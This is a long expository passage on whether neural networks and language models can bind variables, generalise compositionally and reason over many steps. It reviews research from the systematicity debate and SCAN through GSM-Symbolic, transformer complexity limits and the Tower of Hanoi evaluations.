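A relation network can still base its answer on what the objects are, because g receives their full vectors. The relational bottleneck prevents this by passing only the similarities between items to the later layers. Taylor Webb and colleagues reviewed designs of this kind in *The relational bottleneck as an inductive bias for efficient abstraction* (2024).

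Take three items in a row, and suppose the similarity is 1 for identical items and 0 for different ones. The sequences A-B-A and C-D-C then give exactly the same table, and A-B-B gives another:

```
     A-B-A          C-D-C          A-B-B

    1  0  1        1  0  1        1  0  0
    0  1  0        0  1  0        0  1  1
    1  0  1        1  0  1        0  1  1
```

A network that has learned to recognize the first table will give the same answer for C-D-C, even if C and D never appeared in training, because it has no information that could make it treat the two sequences differently. In practice, the similarities between different items are rarely exactly 0. If C and D look alike, their table will differ somewhat from the first one, and the network may confuse C-D-C with C-C-C.

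This restriction can greatly reduce the data needed. In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (2021), Webb, Sinha and Cohen tested a network that stores each image in a memory next to an abstract key. The part of the network that learns the rule receives the keys but never the images. The network trained on tasks with 5 of 100 characters and then performed almost perfectly on the other 95. Ordinary networks, including a transformer and a relation network, generalized much worse from so few characters.

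The restriction also has drawbacks. The later layers do not receive information about whether an item is a dog or a cat, so they cannot answer questions that depend on it unless designers supply it another way. Plain similarity is also symmetric (x · y equals y · x), so it cannot distinguish the chaser from the chased. Designers can avoid this by transforming the two items differently before comparing them, as self-attention does with queries and keys.

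The Abstractor, a variant of the transformer by Altabaa and colleagues, takes this approach. It calculates the attention shares aᵢⱼ from the items as usual. But each position then collects learned vectors that are the same for every input, instead of values computed from the items:

new vector for position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ

The vectors s₁, s₂ and so on work rather like the letters in algebra. The result depends on how the items are related but not on what they are.

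### Same or different

Sameness is perhaps the simplest relation, but image networks had surprising trouble with it. In *Not-So-CLEVR* (2018), Kim, Ricci and Serre trained standard image networks to judge either whether two shapes in a picture were identical or how they were arranged. The networks learned arrangement easily but found sameness much harder, and more training runs on sameness failed as the researchers enlarged the picture, which gave the shapes more places to appear.

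They also tested a relation network, which had done so well on CLEVR. It learned to compare the coloured shapes in its training pictures but did not generalize to new combinations of colour and shape. Its success on CLEVR therefore did not show that it had learned a general idea of sameness.

In another experiment, the researchers put the two shapes into separate images and passed each through the same network before comparing them. The difficulty largely disappeared. This suggests that the network's main problem was separating the shapes, which Greff and colleagues call segregation, rather than comparing them.

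Later networks did much better. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues took networks already trained on large collections of images and trained them further to judge whether shapes were the same. The best was a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and treats them like words. Its judgements were almost perfect even on kinds of picture not seen during the further training. It generalized best when the training shapes had no colour or texture, probably because it then had fewer misleading features to rely on.

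*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), by Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, describes how earlier layers in such networks gather the features of each object and later layers compare the objects. Nobody designed the layers to divide the work this way.

Deep networks can now learn "same" and "different", but some need far more data than others. The vision transformer was pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, whereas a network with a relational bottleneck can learn sameness from a handful of symbols.

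### Binding that nobody built in

Language models offer a stronger test of whether binding can arise from training, since designers gave them no separate mechanism for it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how 13 of these models complete patterns. The main task showed two sequences that followed the rule A-B-A or A-B-B, then the first two items of a third:

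```
iac     ilege   iac
ptest   yi      ptest
ks      ixe     ?
```

The answer here is "ks". The items are random tokens, so a model cannot rely on having seen them together before. Marcus used the same two patterns in his study of seven-month-old infants. The largest Meta Llama 3.1 model the researchers tested got 95% right in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps or using tools.

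They found that the model solves the task in three stages, each carried out by different attention heads:

1. In early layers, some heads compare the items in each finished sequence and mark the last one as A or B, depending on which earlier item it matches.
2. In middle layers, other heads use the pattern of As and Bs to predict which letter comes next.
3. In later layers, a third group finds the item that has this letter in the unfinished sequence and outputs it.

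To test the first stage, Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing "iac ilege iac" and "ilege iac iac". Both end in the token "iac", which is an A in one and a B in the other. They copied the activity of individual heads at that token from one prompt into the other. If a head represented only the token, copying its activity should change nothing. For a small number of heads, copying shifted the model's answer towards the one the other rule would give.

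When the researchers switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads had this effect only when almost none were left.

The symbols are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' output also contains some information about the particular token. But a simple classifier trained on one set of tokens to identify the rule from this output was over 98% accurate on a completely different set. The three stages also appeared in letter puzzles like Hofstadter's and in word analogies. In the word analogies, however, different relations relied on rather different heads, so the model may not have one general mechanism for all of them. The four GPT-2 models, which are older and smaller, did badly on the main task and showed no robust evidence of the first stage.

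In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Marcus argues that only networks that implement operations over variables can explain human language. The language models that solve this task appear to implement such operations. This supports the view that abstract reasoning needs something like symbols, but it is also evidence against the view that people have to build them in.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked where this ability comes from. They trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns, A-B-A and A-B-B, giving them one finished sequence and one to complete in each prompt. To detect a symbol, they computed the average difference in network activity between A-B-A and A-B-B prompts, then added that difference at the last token of the finished sequence. The flip rate is the share of prompts for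 which this change made the network follow the other rule.

The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the data were:

| What varied in training | Least varied | Most varied |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules (with 100 tokens) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

In the middle row, even the networks with a low flip rate had passed 95% accuracy, so they must have solved the task in some other way. For example, a network can rely on the role each token usually plays. Li and Webb trained networks on data in which every token was always an A or always a B, then tested them with the roles reversed. Networks with 100 tokens failed, but those with much larger vocabularies passed. Networks with small vocabularies also developed symbols eventually if training continued long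 after they had mastered the task, which resembles grokking.

Architecture mattered much less. The flip rate stayed at 90% or more when the researchers removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for binding, such as separate queries, keys and values. Even a plain network with no attention reached 100%, although it needed about twice as many training steps.

This result is striking because a plain network is the kind that Marcus criticized in the 1990s and that Greff and his co-authors thought unsuited to binding. It also weakens Rocha and colleagues' argument that networks handle new entities only if designers supply the necessary structure, such as an external memory. But their argument is about entities for which the network has no learned vector. The reversal test was less demanding because it put familiar tokens into unfamiliar roles.

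The plain network also had no segregation problem to solve, because each token arrived in its own part of the input. The small transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages in large language models. They applied the rule by a different method, gradually rotating the vectors, and Li and Webb suspect that the other two stages require more varied rules.

Variety had a similar effect when they tested binding directly. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", a network has to answer "tall". Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt suggests that language models solve such problems by adding the same marker vector to "Bob" and "tall", and a different one to "Alice" and "friendly". The small networks learned such markers, with or without attention. But with a vocabulary of only five tokens, swapping the markers changed the answer just 23% of the time.

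### The reversal curse

A language model can bind "Bob" to "tall" within a prompt and still fail to reverse a relation it learned in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues documented this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it correctly named the celebrity 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

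Celebrities appear in far more texts than their parents, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers therefore also trained models on invented facts, such as that a fictitious person composed a fictitious piece of music. If the training texts always put the name first, the models could not supply the name from the description, and they assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

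A simple explanation is that the network learns by predicting the next token. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more probable after his, but it doesn't train the network to produce his name after hers. A database that stores the fact as two names and a relation can be searched by either name.

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), Wang and Sun suggest a deeper cause. The network may form one representation of Mary Lee Pfeiffer when it reads her name and another when it produces it. If it does not bind the two to the same person, what it learns about one does not help with the other. They also suggest that representations of different people overlap, so learning about one person disturbs the representations of others. They built a network that predicts vectors for whole concepts instead of words, and in their tests it learned to reverse facts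 without seeing any in reverse order.

Their experiments support the binding explanation but do not rule out the simpler one, because their design also changes what the network has to predict. Other researchers have reduced the problem just by adding reversed text to the training data. This fix is workable, but it supplies the second direction of a fact instead of having the network infer it from the first.

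Berglund and colleagues noted that the reversal curse does not apply to facts in the prompt. If the prompt says who someone's mother is, a capable model can name the mother when given the child, or the child when given the mother. Self-attention can compare the two names because both are in the prompt as separate tokens. A fact from training is instead spread across the weights, and the model has to recall it from whichever name the question contains.

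## Recombining known parts in new ways

A network that can tell "the dog chases the cat" from "the cat chases the dog" may still have learned the two sentences separately. People don't seem to learn language this way. Anyone who understands one of these sentences understands the other, and someone who has just learned what a yak is can understand "the yak chases the cat". Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of separately learned parts compositional generalization. Sceptics claimed that neural networks lack it long before deep learning succeeded.

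### The systematicity argument

The classic version of the claim dates from 1988. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued against connectionism, the theory that the mind works as a neural network and not as a system that manipulates symbols. Their argument has three steps:

1. Thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John.
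2. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. Mental representations therefore have constituent structure, as sentences do, and mental processes respond to that structure.
3. A neural network either lacks this structure, and so can't explain systematicity, or has it, and is then merely one way of building a symbolic system.

They compare a mind without constituent structure to a phrase book. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps.

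The same reasoning applies to inference. A network could have one unit for "A and B" and another for "A", and learn that activity in the first should activate the second. That association would not help it infer "C" from "C and D". A rule of logic covers both cases because it refers only to the form of the expression.

Some critics deny that human thought is so systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that it is uncertain how systematic natural languages are, and they set aside idioms such as "kicked the bucket". In an experiment described below, people applied newly learned rules correctly only about 80% of the time. However, these mistakes could come from lapses of attention, and they differ from being able to understand a sentence but not the same sentence with its subject and object swapped.

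Other critics question whether constituent structure explains systematicity. A symbolic program could store sentences as separate words and still have a rule that allows "John" only as the one who loves, so a symbolic theory needs further assumptions too. Constituents also don't have to be symbols in a row. Chater and Oaksford (1990) point out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had already tried many times to give networks structured representations. Smolensky's binding by multiplication, for example, builds both sentences about the dog and the cat from the same vectors.

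In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), the philosopher David Chalmers objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. It would imply that no network can have constituent structure, which he calls demonstrably false because a network can implement a symbolic system. This defeats a sweeping version of the argument, but Fodor and Pylyshyn accept in a footnote that networks can implement symbolic systems. Brian McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) therefore presents the argument as a dilemma. Connectionism fails as a theory of the mind if it can't explain systematicity, and fails as an alternative to the symbolic theory if it explains systematicity by implementing that theory.

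The dilemma matters for deciding which theory belongs in psychology. For AGI, a network that "merely" implements a symbolic system would be enough. It is still an open question whether training will produce such a network or people will have to design it. The attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in language models suggest that training can produce at least some of the necessary mechanisms.

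Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue that networks can't have an expandable memory. A computer can get more memory without any change to its program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself. This is a fair point about bare networks, but a network that writes working text can use it as extra memory without adding units, up to the longest text it can process.

### The SCAN commands

Almost thirty years later, Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the thought experiment into a test. They trained networks to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. Their data set, SCAN, contains all 20,910 commands that a small grammar can form from 13 words. These are some of them:

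```
jump                                  JUMP
jump left                             LTURN JUMP
jump thrice                           JUMP JUMP JUMP
jump opposite left and walk thrice    LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
```

The networks were recurrent. One read each command a word at a time, updating a vector after each word, and a second turned the final vector into actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants, half of them with an attention mechanism, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

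| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other verbs in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other verbs in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

One network still got about 93% of random test commands right after training on only 4% of the commands. But a random sample contains nearly every part in several different contexts, so the test commands closely resemble the training commands.

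The results for "turn left" and "jump" differed so much because the networks had practised using LTURN, the action for "turn left", in many sequences, such as LTURN WALK for "walk left", but had seen JUMP only as the answer to "jump". Inside one network, the vector for "run" was similar to those for "look" and "walk", while the vector for "jump" was not close to any other.

The errors were odd even when accuracy was high. In a typical run of the "turn left" test, the network made 45 mistakes, all on commands that combined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" with something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", a mistake that a person who knew the rule would be unlikely to make.

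When Lake and Baroni told the best network how many actions to produce, its accuracy on longer commands rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Stopping too early was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it, because accuracy still fell from about 96% on sequences of 24 actions to 23% on sequences of 48.

As with Marcus's copying task, the "jump" data fit more than one rule. A learner could conclude that "jump" combines like "walk", or that people only use it by itself. Lake and Baroni concede that the test may be too opaque for a network, so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with eight of these commands and 88.4% with 32. The network could therefore learn to combine "jump", but it needed more examples than they would expect a person to need.

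They found a similar problem in translation. They added the sentence "I am daxy" to an English–French training set 1,000 times, with the invented translation "je suis daxiste". The network then correctly translated only one of eight simple variations such as "he is daxy". It got all eight right with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by a team that included Lake and Baroni, tested new combinations of words that had all appeared in other combinations, and found considerable generalization but no consistent use of rules. A network in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) did substantially better on "jump" because it processes word meanings separately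 from sentence structure. Convolutional networks also improved on the original results, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), but their errors were not systematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

SCAN is a weak test of current language models, which have seen "jump" in many sentences and may have seen SCAN itself. Denny Zhou and colleagues reported in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that an OpenAI model solved at least 99% of every SCAN test, including the longer commands, from 14 examples in the prompt. The prompt showed how to break a command into smaller ones and solve them in order. With ordinary chain-of-thought examples, the model solved only 16% of the longer commands. The model could apply the rules once people had shown it how to divide the problem, which is a weaker achievement than finding the division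 itself.

### Practising on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to the problem with an ordinary transformer of 1.4 million weights, changing its training rather than its design. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on a long series of small languages so that it gets better at learning new ones.

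Each training episode uses a different language:

1. A program invents a set of rules at random. Four words stand for colours, and three others are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours around them.
2. The program uses these rules to produce 14 worked examples and 10 test questions.
3. The network receives the examples together with a question and has to produce the right sequence of colours.
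4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the next episode starts with new rules.

A word's meaning changes from episode to episode, so storing it in the weights is useless. A procedure for working out meanings from examples and combining them helps in all 100,000 episodes. The weights stay fixed during the final test.

That test used a language absent from the training episodes. In one version, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green, because "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first. "Kiki" swaps the sequences on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives blue, green, red, green. Lake and Baroni gave the same examples and questions to 25 people, who had to work out the rules for themselves.

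| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave each word one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |

To model human behaviour, the researchers included typical human mistakes in the training answers at about the rate people made them, which makes the close match in the first row less impressive. A better sign of the network's ability is that the best of ten training runs answered every question correctly when the network always gave its most probable answer.

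The method also worked on SCAN. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" combinations wrong, while the same transformer trained on episodes got 0.22% wrong. In these episodes, Lake and Baroni swapped the meanings of words of the same type. The swaps gave the network information that the original "jump" data lacked about which words are interchangeable. The designers still supplied an assumption, but through the training data instead of the network's structure.

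The network got all the longer SCAN commands wrong. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of converting English sentences into logical form. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works on new questions when the episode resembles the practice episodes, but doesn't extend to kinds of generalization the network hasn't practised. They leave open whether better practice episodes would fix this.

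Even so, the result answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because a standard network became systematic without any symbolic component. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained on many tasks also handled new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

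The implications for large language models are less clear. Ordinary text might provide similar practice, since writers constantly introduce a new name or term and then use it in new sentences. Lake and Baroni did not test this idea, but their preliminary experiments suggested that systematicity was still a challenge for GPT-4, or at least an open question.

### Multiplying long numbers

Long multiplication is another test of composition. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products (9 for three digits, 16 for four), and each product has to go in the right column. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time.

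They also trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then did very well on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the model matched pieces of calculations it had seen in training instead of learning the general method. Such matching can produce partly right answers. The last digit of 37 × 24, for example, depends only on 7 × 4, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the calculation.

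These figures are out of date. In September 2024, Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's o1, which writes a long chain of thought, did reasonably well with numbers of up to nine digits, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. A network that can use tools can avoid the problem.

The limit isn't firm even for networks that answer directly. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, to multiply with written steps, then removed the steps from its training examples a few at a time. The resulting model multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps, while standard training on questions and answers could not get past four digits. Weights that could do the task therefore existed, but standard training did not find them. Dziri's results are good evidence about standard training but poor evidence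 about what a transformer can represent.

### Changing the names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tests whether language models solve school arithmetic problems by applying rules or by relying on their similarity to familiar problems. The researchers turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection, into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The reasoning stays the same, so a model that has learned it should do equally well on all versions.

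Most models did worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed, but the strongest models' scores barely fell. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the original collection and 94.9% on the new versions. With only 100 templates, a model that solves 95% of these problems could easily score two points higher or lower on another set, so chance alone could explain this difference.

A further test added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy on the test fell to about 63% for GPT-4o and about 77% for o1-preview, a newer reasoning model.

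This was a real weakness, though it may not have been a failure to combine known steps. Models that subtracted the five did so correctly, but they were wrong to treat the clause as relevant. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so it makes sense that a system trained on such problems would tend to use them all. Pupils may well make the same mistake, but Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so the drop can't be compared with a human one.

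The smaller drop for o1-preview suggests that training a model to reason in writing helped. The results don't show how a 2026 model would do, and a high score on the same problems would prove little because they are now public. A convincing repeat would need new templates, human scores for comparison, and kinds of irrelevant clauses that the models were not trained on.

### Scale and coverage

Simon Schug and his co-authors claim that scaling up can produce compositional generalization without special design. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), they trained standard networks on families of tasks that share a set of parts, and found that with more data and larger size, the networks succeeded on new combinations of those parts.

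They also proved that a plain network can approximate a broad class of such task families with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of parts. The number of combinations grows much faster. A task with ten slots and five options per slot has only 50 parts but almost ten million combinations. A network that needed separate units for every combination would soon become impossibly large.

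Like the universal approximation theorem, the proof does not show that training will find the right weights. The experiments show this only for training data that cover the space of tasks well enough. The "jump" test deliberately breaks this condition by showing one part in only one context. The SCAN and scaling results are therefore compatible. The 32 extra "jump" commands had already shown how much a little coverage can help, but a hundred times more data would not help if "jump" still never appeared in combination.

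Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, also stress coverage but are more sceptical, arguing that scale alone does not guarantee compositional generalization. They propose generating training data from explicit structures such as knowledge graphs and formal logic. They also note that modular designs can reduce the data needed if the modules match the structure of the task. Their case for changing direction depends on whether ordinary data lack the necessary coverage in a given field, which they don't measure in general.

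In *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, Ingram and Merritt (2025) took a transformer with 1.7 million weights and trained it further on each of 302 ARC puzzles, using 400 generated examples per puzzle. On 210 of the puzzles, it got more than 80% of the cells right but fewer than 10% of the whole grids, a gap that training does not seem to close. Ingram and Merritt conclude that the transformer's design lets the network learn local patterns but not combine them.

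High accuracy on individual cells and low accuracy on whole grids do not by themselves show that a network has special difficulty combining parts. If a network gets each cell right with a probability of 0.97, and its errors are independent, it will get a grid of 100 cells entirely right only 0.97¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 5%. Many ARC puzzles also change only a few cells, so merely copying the input can get well over 80% of cells right.

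Ingram and Merritt have stronger evidence from an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a separate transformer for each of 400 puzzles with up to a million examples. On average, the networks solved 77.7% of test grids for puzzles that Ingram and Merritt had classed as well suited to transformers, and 51.9% for those classed as very badly suited, which require repeated steps or a search. One puzzle about fitting shapes into a space stayed at 0% even with more data of the same kind.

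This is a plausible limit for a small network that has to draw the grid without intermediate steps. The small network's result is weak evidence about frontier models that write out their reasoning and revise their answers, and such models now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles. The result probably also depends on how the network was set up, since Vakde's small transformer did much better on ARC puzzles.

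Companies rarely publish their training data, so it is difficult to check whether a combination that looks new to a frontier model was already in that data. Invented languages avoid much of this problem because only the prompt defines the words. The most informative questions would use longer sentences and new structures, which Lake and Baroni's network failed to handle on SCAN and COGS.

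## Reasoning in many steps

Long multiplication and the longer SCAN commands need many steps, each building on the one before. Sceptics expect neural networks to fail at such tasks because a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take before it answers, and because small errors build up over many steps.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone keeps swapping two of them. A person can find the final order by writing down the arrangement after every swap:

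```
start            A B C D E
swap 1 and 2     B A C D E
swap 2 and 5     B E C D A
swap 1 and 3     C E B D A
```

A bare network receives the whole list of swaps and has to give the final order in one pass. Each layer processes all positions at once, so only the layers run one after another. If the network carried out one swap per layer, 32 layers could handle only 32 swaps.

A network can work faster by merging swaps. For example, the first two swaps have the same effect as one move that puts the second cup first, the fifth cup second and the first cup fifth. The network can merge all neighbouring pairs of swaps at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

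Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general limit of this kind. They assume that a transformer stores each number with on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. Such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if a family of circuits, one for each input length, solves it and meets these conditions:

- The circuits consist of threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and check whether the count reaches (or stays below) a set number.
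- The longest path from input to output has the same maximum length for every n.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Merrill and Sabharwal's result is slightly stronger, because a single simple procedure can generate all the circuits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than is practical.

Tracking five cups through any number of swaps probably lies outside TC⁰. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in the class NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to log n. Complexity theorists expect that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. With four or fewer cups, the swaps have enough mathematical structure for shallow circuits to solve the problem.

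The limit comes from parallel processing, not from anything specific to attention. Transformers train efficiently because hardware can process all positions at once, and Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. Removing the limit from a bare network would probably mean giving up some of that efficiency.

### Writing steps down or adding layers

The proof does not cover a network that reads its own output. Such a network can write down the arrangement after each swap, and each new token gets another pass through all the layers. The same two researchers later proved that if a transformer can write a number of tokens that grows as a power of the input length, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including the cup problem and many much harder ones.

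However, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a few written steps are not enough for problems like the cups, because the number of steps has to grow faster than log n. Widening the layers helps even less, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of n.

They also give the main practical reply to their own earlier theorem, which is about inputs of unlimited length. If the number of layers grows in proportion to log n, a transformer can do any task that requires keeping track of a fixed number of states. The cups qualify, since they have only 120 possible arrangements. It can also tell whether a path connects two points in a graph, a set of points joined by links. The researchers calculated what this means for networks of realistic depth:

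| Layers | Longest input for tracking states | Largest graph for finding a path |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 symbols | 128 points |
| 80 | about 440,000 symbols | 2.1 billion points |

Every four extra layers double the input length a network is guaranteed to handle, and every two double the graph size, though a network might do better by some other method. In experiments, the depth that transformers needed for hard tasks of this type closely matched the theory. So the theorem hardly restricts an 80-layer network on this kind of task in practice, but it still gives a good reason to let networks write out their work on problems that have no such shortcut.

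### Learning to deduce

Deduction from if-then rules has a similar structure. If every rule has one condition, such as "if A then B", checking whether A implies Z means looking for a path from A to Z. Rules with several conditions, such as "if A and B then C", are harder. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a bare transformer cannot decide whether a set of such rules is consistent for long inputs, on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time.

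In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson tested whether transformers can learn deduction. They trained a network on invented facts and rules in plain English, and asked it whether a given statement followed from them. It got about 99% of new questions right, and over 95% when the proofs needed more steps than any in its training data.

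Honghua Zhang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). They proved that a network with n layers can, with the right weights, solve every puzzle in their collection whose proof takes up to n − 2 steps. The network they trained was nearly perfect on puzzles from the program that generated its training data, but did much worse on puzzles from another program, although the logic was identical. It had relied partly on statistical clues, such as the number of rules in a puzzle, since a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules.

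As with Marcus's copying task, the training data fitted both the intended rule and an easier one. Both teams tested networks on their own, which can guess an answer without constructing a proof. If a model has to write out its proof, a separate program can check the proof and reject it if it contains an error.

### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun has argued in talks that a model is more likely to make an error when it writes more steps. If it gets each step right with probability 1 − e, it gets all n steps right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless answer is about 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun concludes that generating text token by token cannot support long reasoning.

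The calculation is correct if errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. But a long answer contains a few difficult decisions and many tokens that a model almost never gets wrong, such as the last part of a word. The chance of errors also depends on the difficulty of the whole task. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, runs each agent six times on every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64.

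If a model that is 99% accurate per step notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9% per step, and its chance of getting 100 steps right rises from 37% to 90%. But an error that goes unnoticed becomes part of the text the model reads next and can lead to more errors. The danger in LeCun's formula is therefore real, but experiments are needed to measure how fast reliability falls.

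*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme demonstration of correction, in which a system called MAKER correctly made every move in the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

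MAKER uses a separate call to a language model for each move. It samples answers until one of them leads every other by k votes, and discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, since these often contain mistakes. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

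With LeCun's 99% accuracy and a lead of four votes, the chance of selecting a wrong move is about one in 96 million. The chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 99%, compared with practically zero without voting.

Voting does not correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, because most of the votes will then contain the mistake. The method also needs a task that someone can divide into small steps in advance, and most research or business problems are not like that. MAKER is an engineered hybrid, because people designed both the division into steps and the voting. It refutes the claim that a language model's errors must ruin every long computation, but it does not show that a model can organise such a computation for itself.

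### The collapse in Apple's puzzles

Five months earlier, the same puzzle had seemed to show the opposite. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with standard versions of the same models. One pair was DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They chose puzzles whose rules stay the same while the size varies, and a simulator checked every move:

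- The Tower of Hanoi gets harder with more disks.
- In checker jumping, the solver swaps two groups of coloured checkers by sliding and jumping them.
- In blocks world, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.
- In river crossing, several pairs have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be left with another pair's partner unless their own is present.

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models wrote less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

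The collapse looks less mysterious in view of how fast the puzzle grows. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant rate of errors makes success fall off steeply:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

The real models did well up to five or six disks and then failed, a pattern closer to the 99% column. But a constant error rate does not explain why they wrote less on harder puzzles.

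*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributes the failures to the tests. One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which would take over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, and the limit was 64,000. This objection holds for the largest puzzles, but the 255 moves for eight disks would take only about 2,550 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a test in which the model had to give only a few moves at a time, with ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten. The model still began to fail at around eight disks.

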